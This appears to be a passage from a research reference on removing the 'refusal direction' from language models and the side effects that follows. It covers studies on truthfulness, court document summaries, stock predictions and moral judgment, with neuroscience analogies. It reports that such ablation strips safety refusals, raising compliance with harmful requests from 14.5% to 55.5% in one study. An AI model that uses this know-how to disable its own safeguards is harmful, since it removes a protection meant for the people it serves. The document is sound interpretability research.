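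A lower TruthfulQA score can mean different things depending on the test format. When models write their own answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that stops declining will make more errors without having lost any knowledge. When models choose among given answers, they can't gain anything by declining, so a lower score means that they now favour more of the false ones. This would be a bigger problem for using ablation to find out what a model knows, since the edited model would be less reliable on facts than the original. Wuhrmann and colleagues take their result to mean that ablation makes the model somewhat less truthful. They report no random-direction control, but general damage is an unlikely explanation because the other three scores stayed stable.

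Tone also changed on the court documents. Unwanted disclaimers fell from 7.9% of outputs to 5.1%, and the share of summaries that softened or left out explicit details fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. This last result is uncertain because a single judge model produced it, several judge models had agreed poorly on what counts as softening, and the two versions wrote summaries of different lengths. However, when the researchers read through the summaries, they also found that the intact model sometimes left out crucial facts about an offence that the ablated model kept. Translation quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. A member of the court's IT staff who informally tried the ablated model noticed that it had become wordier.

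Fuller summaries look like a small case of release, and here the evidence doesn't depend on the ablation. Wuhrmann and colleagues gave five intact models every request three times. When a model refused a request or added a warning at least once, it usually did so on only one or two of the three attempts and completed the task without either on the rest. The intact models could therefore already translate and summarise this material.

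The researchers tuned the ablation for court work, using requests that the model refused. However, its effects went beyond what the court needed, and the model's compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### 21,600 stock calls

All of these tests include some questions close to what a model might refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for side effects in predicting whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks, a task with nothing to refuse. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for removing a refusal direction from a model's weights.)

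The study tested four models, an original and a refusal-ablated version from each of two families, Gemma and Qwen. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a set of analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate between optimists and pessimists, then called the stock "up" or "down". It also had to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, choose a time horizon, list the main risks and write a one-sentence "confession" giving the truth that counted against its decision. Both versions in a family saw exactly the same text. The stocks were 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, over 18 weeks in spring and summer 2026. Each model made every call five times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in all.

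None of the models refused a single call. The table shows how the ablated versions nevertheless differed from the originals.

| What Fafuła measured | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words of confession | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
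| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

The rise in optimism is the best supported of these effects. Fafuła had registered the prediction before collecting the data, and in each family the ablated version was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks. Both versions were given text about the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen), so a rising market can't explain it.

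The finding about words of doubt is weaker. Fafuła had meant to fix the list of words before the data were in but did so only afterward, and therefore treats the result as exploratory. The result also depends on what counts as doubt. Explicit words of uncertainty became rarer after ablation in both model families. If concessions count as well, doubt rises slightly in Gemma and still falls in Qwen.

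After ablation, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by more than a tenth of the whole scale, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth, a statistically significant but tiny drop. Gemma's change is clearer at the low end of the scale, where calls with a stated confidence of 0.6 or less went from 16% of the total to 30%. Gemma's decisions were still as steady as before. In all four models, between 91% and 95% of repeated calls agreed with one another.

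Some effects appeared in only one model family. The original Qwen model chose a one-week horizon nearly every time, and ablation cut the share of one-week choices by 42 percentage points. Gemma almost always chose one week, both before and after ablation.

None of the models could predict the market. The ablated models were more optimistic, calling "up" more often, but they were no better at telling rising stocks from falling ones. This shift can look like skill because it raises accuracy when most stocks rise. Suppose that 60% of stocks rise in some week and that a model's calls are unrelated to the outcomes. If it calls "up" half of the time, it will be right on 50% of its calls. If it calls "up" 62% of the time, it will be right on 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.4, or 52.4%.

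On the large companies, the ablated Gemma model's calls would have earned 0.57% a week when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original model's results stayed close to zero in both cases. If the study had covered only the rising weeks, readers could easily have mistaken the gains for a stock-picking ability that refusal had been suppressing.

### What a task without refusals rules out

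A strength of this design is that the original models never refused on this task, so the removal of refusals can't explain any change seen after ablation.

The design also avoids a selection problem. Suppose an intact model answers only the 20 mildest of 100 harmful requests and its ablated version answers all 100. If the ablated version's answers are longer or less hedged on average, the cause may be the edit or the 80 extra requests. Fafuła's study pairs each call by an ablated model with the original model's call on the same stock in the same week, so the two sets of answers are directly comparable.

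Fafuła also argues that the models had not simply become less inhibited, since a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both families, and concludes by elimination that the changes are collateral damage. This second argument is less convincing than the first because it relies on a very small fall in Gemma's average confidence, and nobody has established that an uninhibited model must state higher confidence.

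The refusal direction can also affect a model on requests that it never refuses. In the toy model at the start of this reference, even answered requests averaged 1.4 along the refusal direction, so ablation changes the model's state on requests that it would have answered anyway. A stock call may likewise produce a mild risk signal along the direction, far too weak to cause a refusal but strong enough to make the forecast more cautious. Removing that signal would make the model more optimistic. This would still be an off-target effect, but it would come from removing something the direction normally does, whereas "damage" suggests that ablation has broken something.

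Ablation seems unlikely to have broken the models generally. All four models always produced output in the required format, and the two Qwen versions scored equally well on every instruction-following check. The ablated Gemma model did worse on one check: when asked what would change its answer, it named a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% before ablation.

The main weakness is that Fafuła used ablated models made and published by a third party that has not fully disclosed its procedure, so the edited models may differ from the originals in more than the removal of a refusal direction. Fafuła also does not report a comparison with a random edit of similar size, which would show whether the optimism is related to refusal. The result of that comparison is hard to guess. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), interventions along random directions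 had no systematic effect on how often a model declined to answer, but in the six-model comparison above, random ablation changed how several models answered questions about their own earlier replies.

Two mishaps show how easily other differences between an edited model and its original can be mistaken for effects of ablation. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discovered this by checking the text the models received, then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier pilot had compared two models whose weights had been compressed by different methods. It appeared to show that ablation removes doubt altogether, but the cleaner study overturned that conclusion. Anyone who compares a downloaded edited model with its original faces the same risk.

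The study also covers only two model families, one role, one language (Polish) and one 18-week period in which the market mostly rose. Fafuła notes that the optimism might be part of a broader shift towards agreeable or positive answers, which only a test outside finance could reveal. These two edited models clearly call stocks "up" more often than their originals. Removing the refusal direction probably caused this, but a controlled test is still needed.

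### Moral content and moral judgment

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removing the refusal direction had almost no side effects on moral judgment. Moral judgment is an obvious place to look for side effects because refusing a harmful request seems to involve some grasp of right and wrong. The test used OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training.

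Ablation took the model from refusing a quarter of the requests to refusing none. Reblitz-Richardson found that moral content was still decodable afterwards, since a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell moral from neutral material with 100% accuracy. The model's own moral judgments also stayed essentially the same, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions.

The result for decodability is less impressive than it sounds, partly because of geometry. Reblitz-Richardson describes the model's moral content by a subspace with three dimensions, built from three collections of moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The refusal direction r has only 0.10 of its length inside this subspace. For any vector v of length one in the subspace, the dot product v·r is therefore at most 0.10. Removing the component along r leaves v with a length of at least

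√(1 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.995

so the subtraction can shorten it by no more than about half a percent. Taken by itself, the subtraction could hardly have erased the moral content. The experiment adds that the layers working on the altered stream didn't lose it either.

The classifier is also a very easy test to pass. It had scored 100% at each of the 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, most of them before the model had learned to refuse anything. A measure that is always at its maximum can't detect a mild loss. MMLU has the same problem to a lesser degree. The model also may not use the information that a classifier can find in its activations.

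The behavioural result deserves more weight because a score around 0.74 had room to fall and because it measures what the model does with moral content. If refusal and moral judgment relied on the same representation, we would expect moral judgment to get at least somewhat worse when refusal disappeared completely, even if refusal were the more fragile of the two. In OLMo-3, the moral judgment score fell by no more than 0.02.

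The ablation result comes from OLMo-3 alone, and there are reasons to expect other models to differ. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to find out which information affects refusal. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what influenced it lay outside the moral subspace. In a Llama model, refusal depended on moral content much more broadly. In a Qwen model, the directions for refusal and moral disapproval had a cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.10 in OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction could well affect moral judgment more in models where the two overlap more.

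### Several directions, and what they carry

What ablation changes and what it leaves intact may depend on what the refusal direction contains. Studies that compare several kinds of refusal have begun to show that a good part of this content concerns how a model refuses.

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of request that chat models decline. They found that adding any of them raised refusals by similar amounts, but the wording of the refusals depended on which direction they added. Adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human. The direction from incomplete requests produced brief statements of confusion, and directions from harmful requests produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

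To see why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small set of features that were active across all eleven kinds of refusal, and many others that were active in only one or a few kinds. Some of these more specific features were tied to a style, such as a terse "I don't understand", and others to a subject, such as the disclaimers that accompany legal advice. Each refusal direction combines the shared features with its own selection of the more specific ones.

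Khindkar and Povarova more sharply separated the form of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They took questions that a Gemma model already declined to answer, such as requests to reveal its own instructions, and added to its activations the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but in different words. When asked for the full text of its safety guidelines, it had originally introduced itself as an AI assistant. With the direction added, it said it could not give out information that might be used to harm others. Safety-related words, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16, so the effect depended on the direction and not merely on disturbing the model.

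The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases like "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. Each condition had only ten prompts, but the main effect also appeared in a smaller Gemma model, where safety words rose from 1.72 to 6.37. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that a standard refusal direction is best understood as a mixture. One component they isolated, which distinguishes harmful from neutral requests, has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the standard direction. Squaring this gives 0.46, so a little less than half of that component lies along the standard direction.

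If a refusal direction encodes the language of risk, caution and disclaimers, removing it should make that language rarer even in replies that are not refusals. This fits the drop in disclaimers in the court documents and in words of uncertainty in the stock calls. It might also explain some of the loss on TruthfulQA, if the wariness that produces refusals also helps a model avoid repeating conspiracy theories. The evidence is indirect, because Joad and colleagues, and Khindkar and Povarova, changed the wording of refusals by *adding* directions. Inferring that removing one changes the wording of a stock forecast through the same mechanism is an extrapolation.

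This account also doesn't explain why stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Fafuła suggests looking at the angle between the refusal direction and whatever direction a model uses for optimism or caution. The formula for ablation shows how this could work. Let o be a vector of length one along which some model represents confidence. Before ablation, the model's confidence on a given input is x·o. After ablation it is

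x′·o = x·o − (x·r)(r·o)

For an input with x·r = 1.4, the average for answered requests in the toy model, ablation lowers confidence by 0.35 if r and o overlap slightly (r·o = 0.25) and raises it by 0.35 if they are slightly opposed (r·o = −0.25). Two models could therefore respond to ablation in opposite ways just because the angle between r and o differs.

Fafuła left this measurement to future work. It would be a good test because it could rule out the subtraction as the direct cause of the change in confidence. The subtraction could not be the direct cause if the angles had the wrong signs, or if the two directions were at right angles (r·o = 0). At right angles, the subtraction would leave x·o unchanged, so any change in confidence would have to arise in the later layers as they respond to a stream without its r component.

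## How does the rest of a model react to the missing direction?

Removing a direction from the residual stream changes the input to every later layer, so those layers may behave differently even though nobody has edited them. Neurologists have dealt with the same problem for more than a century, because damage to one part of a brain can change how distant, uninjured parts work. The damaged part will look more important than it was if an intact part stops doing its own job, and less important if an intact part makes up for the loss.

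### Damage at a distance

In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the term diaschisis for a change of function in an intact part of the brain connected to a damaged part. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* (Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, 2022) explains that he originally meant a loss of excitability. Nearly all long-range connections in the human cortex are excitatory, so an injury deprives distant areas of input that helped keep them active.

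Researchers have since widened the term to cover changes in how closely the activity of different brain regions is linked. In one group of stroke patients, activity in an uninjured region involved in attention had become less synchronized with activity in its counterpart in the other hemisphere. The weaker this link was, the more the patients tended to neglect one side of space. Six months later, the link was back to normal.

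Diaschisis doesn't always fade. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes a man known as SM, who injured his head in a car accident at 18 and has had trouble recognising objects and faces since. He could name only 61% of ordinary pictures, while people of his age averaged 97%. Scans showed a lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right side of his brain, though doctors might have expected damage on both sides from difficulties so severe. The matching area on the left was intact but still responded abnormally when he was 47.

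In an earlier study, that area on the left looked normal when SM only viewed objects but abnormal when he had to tell them apart. An easy test can therefore miss a remote effect, which is another reason not to rely on easy benchmarks after an ablation.

### Silenced areas and learned skills

Neuroscientists often study what a brain area does by briefly silencing it and watching which behaviour suffers. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that this can be badly misleading. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water, then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw. All five rats had mastered the task, but after the injection they seldom got the timing right, and their paw movements lost their practised form. Stimulating the same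 area with light also disrupted the skill.

Rats whose motor cortex the laboratory had destroyed could still perform the learned movement when tested five to ten days later, which is evidence against the natural conclusion that the motor cortex produces it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers noticed the discrepancy by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, had accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it hadn't practised in between and so could not have relearned the skill.

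Otchy and colleagues suspected that silencing the motor cortex had disturbed other areas that receive input from it and produce the movement themselves. They couldn't check this in rats because nobody knew exactly which areas those were, so they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. In these birds, a small area called Nif sends excitatory input to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song.

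When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs degraded into something like the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, didn't do this, so the effect didn't come from the drug leaking into HVC. But when the researchers destroyed Nif instead, the birds resumed singing two days later, almost exactly as before.

To see what happened during those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif had larger changes in HVC activity,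 which suggests that the missing input, not the current, caused the changes.

The researchers used a simulation to find a possible explanation for the recovery. When a chain of model neurons lost input like Nif's, activity moved along it more slowly and often died out before the end, just as the real birds had sung more slowly and broken off early before they recovered. The chain worked again once each neuron adjusted its own firing threshold to restore its usual level of activity. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could have produced the same result.

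Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour suddenly fails without the area's activity, even though the area supplies none of the necessary information. An *instructive* area contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif is permissive for an adult finch's song, and the refusal direction could similarly be permissive for reasoning. A refusal-ablated model might reason badly because its later layers need the usual value along that direction to work properly, even though the direction carries none of the reasoning.

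Remote effects may also look like gains or new traits. The optimism in Fafuła's stock calls could be an example, and so could altered responses in the features that carry evidence of tampering, which are discussed later with introspection. To judge such cases, we need to know how a disturbance spreads through a transformer.

### How normalisation spreads a change

A typical transformer normalises the residual stream vector before each layer, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. This keeps the layers' inputs in a similar range, but it also means that deleting one part of the vector changes the strength of all the other parts.

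Take the vector (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now remove the first component. The remaining vector is (0, 4, 0), its length is 4, and dividing by that gives (0, 1, 0). The second component has risen from 0.8 to 1.0 of the vector's length. Later layers read a signal that is 25% stronger, and nobody edited it. (Common forms of normalisation differ in detail, and some subtract an average first, but they have this effect too.)

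More generally, let c be the cosine similarity between the stream and the deleted direction. Normalisation then multiplies everything at right angles to that direction by

1 / √(1 − c²)

The factor is 1.25 in the example, where c is 0.6, but it is only about 1.005 if c is 0.1. The effect on a real model therefore depends on how much of the stream's length lies along the refusal direction, which can differ from one request to the next.

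Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this kind of rescaling just before a model's output. They removed the contributions of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) by setting a head's output to zero or replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text. They examined one head closely on the 2% of tokens where it helped most. The final normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

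A small amplification can matter because it applies to the model's whole score for an answer. Suppose the correct next token has a score, or logit, of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, only 0.21 below the original. If it scales everything up by 4%, the logit becomes 15.08, which is higher than the original.

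Rushing and Nanda saw increases like this after deleting a head that had been supporting the correct answer. Only the final normalisation came after that head, so no later layer could have compensated for its loss. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Such an improvement is real, but it doesn't mean that the deleted part was suppressing anything.

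### Activations that no input produces

Ablation can also leave the residual stream in a state that no input would produce. Training shapes how a model responds to the activations that occur during training, so it may behave erratically on others. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. After they discovered the role of normalisation, they warned that many apparent repairs might be uninteresting side effects of putting a model into such a state.

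*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides a scale for how far an ablation goes. The researchers gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false but otherwise identical, and looked at neurons that respond differently to the two. On the scale, +1 is a neuron's value on the statement the model is reading, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron doesn't distinguish between them. Deleting a neuron's output sets it to zero, but an output of zero can fall anywhere on this scale.

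We can apply the scale to the toy model from the start of this reference. Refused requests averaged 6.4 along the refusal direction and answered requests averaged 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9 and one unit of the scale is 2.5. For a refused request, 6.4 corresponds to +1 and 1.4 to −1. Ablation sets the value to 0, which corresponds to

(0 − 3.9) / 2.5 = −1.56

The ablation goes more than half a unit past the state in which the model answers requests. A request the model would have answered anyway also moves to that point, from −1 to −1.56.

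In the four chat models, Ahmad and colleagues found a simple rule that predicted how later components respond to values between −1 and +1. Outside that range, the response levelled off and the rule no longer held. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way after an ablation that overshoots as it does in its normal range.

### A pathway that only the intervention uses

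Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how an edit can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which is just x. The third unit does all the work. The first stores x but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always zero.

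Makelov and colleagues studied patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's state on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose the network is processing 2 and we patch in its state from processing 6, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The patch produces this output by using information from the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit. The third unit, which really stores the number, still holds 2, so the changed output makes it look as if we have found the direction that stores the number when we have not.

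Ablation has the same weakness. If we ablate that direction while the network is processing 2, the hidden values become (1, −1, 2) and the output is 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The network no longer works, which makes the direction appear necessary even though the intact network doesn't need it. The first unit never reaches the output, and the second is always zero. An ablation can therefore make a direction look essential by creating a harmful signal, without removing a useful one.

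Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". The researchers trained a direction inside one MLP layer to control which name the model chose. Patching along that direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, strengthened the preference by 8%. Such effects can easily arise in this layer because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its hidden activations have no influence on its output.

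Other researchers dispute whether dormant pathways are the right explanation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general account, proving that the effects of patching the separate parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 percentage points.

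A training procedure that rewards large effects tends to find such parts. In one small model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to aim for the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

Refusal directions seem less vulnerable to this problem. A difference of average activations is computed without optimizing for a change in the output, although researchers usually compute several candidates and keep one that works well. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream, where refusal ablation acts, is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer. Still, a refusal-ablated model might answer a question using computations that the intact model doesn't use, and we couldn't tell this from its answer alone.

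### Compensation

In some models, when researchers remove one layer's contribution, later layers restore much of it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters complete factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different sentence. In their examples, a slightly later attention layer began to contribute more to the original answer. Across 1,209 sentences, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit when the altered layer was in the middle of the network.

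Part of this recovery came from attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. In the intact model, some late MLP layers lower the leading answer's logit. Suppose an attention head adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, for a net contribution of 3. If we delete the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit drops by 3 instead of 10, even though no other part has replaced the head's contribution.

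Rushing and Nanda traced much of the compensation in individual cases to small groups of such neurons. They also found that compensation was very irregular, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and more than make up for removing the head on another, so that the model did better without it. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to follow simple rules.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that components which seem to react to damage are usually counterweights that already oppose the main signal in the intact model. A backup that switches on only after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then jump. A counterweight would change steadily with the signal. So they varied the signal in steps and found that a later component's contribution E to the correct verdict closely followed a straight line,

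E = a + gλ

where λ is the position on their scale from +1 to −1, and a and g are constants for that component (a may differ between true and false statements). Lines fitted to three positions predicted the results at others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative g. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in this task, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

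This is good evidence that a lot of apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage. But the task needed only a one-word answer, "true" or "false", and the researchers had selected components associated with words about truth. It is unknown whether longer answers work the same way.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that look irrelevant in the intact model and become important only after the main component is removed. The same straight line can produce this pattern without the switch that Ahmad and colleagues reject. If a = 2 and g = −2, a component contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, and contributes 2 when the signal is gone, where λ = 0. Whether the response is a switch or a straight line, testing components one at a time in an intact model can miss what they will do after an ablation.

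Compensation can therefore hide a role that the refusal direction normally has in reasoning. If other parts of the model made up for 70% of the performance lost by removing the direction, the remaining decline on a benchmark might be too small to notice.

Directional ablation deletes the direction throughout the model, including anything that later layers write along it, so those layers can compensate for the loss only through other directions. Such compensation may be why some refusal-ablated models still refuse under certain system prompts, although nobody has traced those refusals to it.

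### How lesioning a model differs from lesioning a brain

In the finches, HVC recovered because its neurons could adjust over hours and days. After a stroke, such adjustments can continue for months. A language model's weights don't change while it runs, so a refusal-ablated model can't recover this way and, in this respect, remains like a finch in the first minutes after the drug. Any compensation happens immediately, and any disturbance to the model's later layers persists across requests.

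Otchy and colleagues discovered the remote effect by comparing temporary silencing with permanent destruction. Making the edit permanent doesn't help here, because Arditi and colleagues proved that removing a direction from a model's weights is equivalent to deleting it from the activations. Further training would let the rest of the model adapt, but it might also teach the model new abilities, and then we couldn't tell which ones it had before.

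Experiments on models allow much better controls than studies of brain injuries. A brain injury rarely damages only one functional area, and nobody can undo it. Researchers can delete exactly one direction from a model, restore it, and repeat the test on the same input as often as they like. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers also know every connection in the network and can read every value in it, though they often don't know what those values mean.

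Researchers can separate the direct effect of an ablation from the response of later layers by running the ablation twice, first with everything after the removed component held at its values from the intact run, and then with the later layers free to respond. The difference between the two results is due to the later layers. Rushing and Nanda similarly isolated the effect of normalisation by comparing runs in which the scaling factor could change with runs in which they froze it. The same comparison would be useful for refusal ablation. If a model solves a problem after ablation but fails again when the scaling factors stay at their intact values, its success depended on the rescaling.

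Even with these controls, a model's behaviour after damage may be weak evidence of what the damaged part normally does. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) deleted weights from five models of about a billion parameters each and checked more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They found some resemblance to human aphasia but much larger differences, although earlier studies had reported that damaged models reproduce particular types of it. The damaged models got stuck in repetitive loops in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of the human texts, and almost never showed the word-finding trouble that appeared in 22% of the human texts.

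One damaged model, asked to describe a scene, wrote that its description was good and then apologised that it could not fulfil the request. The damage seems to have produced a refusal even though the request gave no reason for one. But in models with 7 billion parameters, deleting a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and problems appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers together.

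Roll and colleagues acknowledge that their lesions may put a model into states that never occurred in training. They repeated the experiment with average values instead of zeros and got very similar results, which makes it less likely that the symptoms came from using zeros. Even so, they treat the pattern of symptoms after a lesion as the result of a stress test and do not infer the damaged component's normal function from it.

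## When damage improves performance, has a hidden ability been released?

Brain damage occasionally makes a person or an animal better at something. Neurologists call this paradoxical facilitation, and it is the nearest medical parallel to a model that solves more problems after researchers delete its refusal direction. In both cases, the improvement alone is not convincing evidence that the missing part had been holding an ability back. That probably did happen in a few of the neurological cases, where other evidence supports it.

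### Injuries that cancel out

In the classic case, from the 1960s, James Sprague showed that damage to a cat's cortex can impair its visual attention, and that further damage, to a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus, can restore it. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) reviews later studies that reproduced the Sprague effect with the two lesions in either order, with damage in other places, and in rats. Human cases are rare, but one patient ignored everything on the left after an injury to the right parietal lobe. A second injury, to an area in the left frontal lobe that helps control eye movements, ended the neglect.

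The cats could attend normally before any surgery, so the second lesion restored an ability rather than creating one. How it did so is less clear. It may have released the ability by damaging an area that was inhibiting an intact one, which could then work again. Or it may have changed the balance between excitation and inhibition near the first injury and so started a period of relearning, in which case the brain rebuilt the ability.

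Sajid and colleagues simulated the relearning explanation in a model that hears a word, repeats it and learns from feedback. The undamaged model got 95% right over 100 trials. When they weakened the connections that link a sound to the word it stands for, the model got 62% right. In other runs, they added a second lesion on the twentieth trial, to the connections that carry the model's expectations from one moment to the next. The model then got 84.5% right if the second lesion was mild, but only 34% if it was severe.

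The mild lesion helped because it increased learning in the connections that the first lesion had weakened. With the severe lesion, most of the learning shifted to the newly damaged connections. Sajid and colleagues offer this as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not as an explanation of Sprague's cats. It can't explain gains in a refusal-ablated model either, since a language model's weights don't change while it runs. Still, the simulation shows why testing only one size of lesion can mislead. Someone could conclude from the mild lesion alone that the second set of connections had been hindering the simulated model, or from the severe lesion alone that the model couldn't do without them.

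### Better than healthy

The cats returned to normal, but some people with brain damage do better than healthy people on some tasks. The best-known example involves arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks. Each puzzle is a false equation in Roman numerals that you have to correct by moving one stick. Most people can solve the puzzles that require changing a number, but they find it much harder to correct III = III + III, where you have to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign to get III = III = III.

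In *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005) gave such puzzles to 35 patients with a single brain lesion and 23 healthy people. Among patients with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, toward the side of the frontal lobe, 82% solved the hardest type, compared with only 43% of the healthy participants.

The researchers had predicted this odd result. They were testing a theory that the lateral frontal cortex narrows the responses a person considers for a task. This usually helps, but in the hardest puzzles it rules out the answer, because people assume that only the numbers can change. Patients with damage to this area should therefore consider more possibilities. Correctly predicting a surprising result is better evidence than explaining it afterward, but the study compared different people, and nobody had tested the patients before their injuries.

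If the theory is right, the damage led the patients to look for solutions where the healthy participants hadn't. Even then, this isn't release in the sense that matters for refusal ablation, because nothing suggests that the healthy participants had worked out the solution and failed to report it. Ablation could similarly change how a model searches when it reasons in writing before it answers, by making it pursue lines of thought that it would otherwise have dropped.

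Brain stimulation studies avoid the problem of comparing patients with other people, since researchers can randomly assign healthy volunteers to conditions. In *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, Chi and Snyder (2011) had 60 volunteers solve 27 matchstick puzzles that all required the same trick, to make it a habit. The volunteers then tried puzzles that needed a different idea, with electrodes over their temples. One group received a weak current meant to make the left anterior temporal lobe less excitable and the right one more so. Another group received the reverse, and a third received sham stimulation, in which the current stopped after 30 seconds.

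In the group with the left side damped, 12 of the 20 volunteers solved the hardest puzzle, compared with 4 of 20 in the sham group. The group with reversed current received just as much stimulation, but only 5 of its 20 volunteers solved the puzzle, which suggests that the gain depended on the direction of the current and not merely on disturbing the brain. However, the groups are small, and comparing 12 with 5 gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that the current's direction mattered is weaker than the evidence for some effect.

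Chi and Snyder write that they can't determine why the stimulation helped. It may have loosened the habit, made it easier to switch methods or promoted insight directly, and it may have acted through distant parts of the brain. A later study, *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (2017), found no significant effect on verbal insight. This makes it less plausible that stimulation can unlock a general "insight" ability, though the study used a different design, so it isn't a failed replication.

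The best support for release comes from studies of attention. On one account of spatial neglect, the two halves of the brain inhibit each other, so damping one should make the other more responsive. Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret (2006), in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans*, review experiments in which healthy people's attention improved after researchers briefly disrupted one side of the brain with magnetic pulses. The claim of release here is based on a known kind of connection between the two sides, and it predicts where the improvement should appear. But if the two sides compete, a gain on one may come with a loss on the other, and testing only one side would make a shift of attention look like an increase.

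### Gregory's radio

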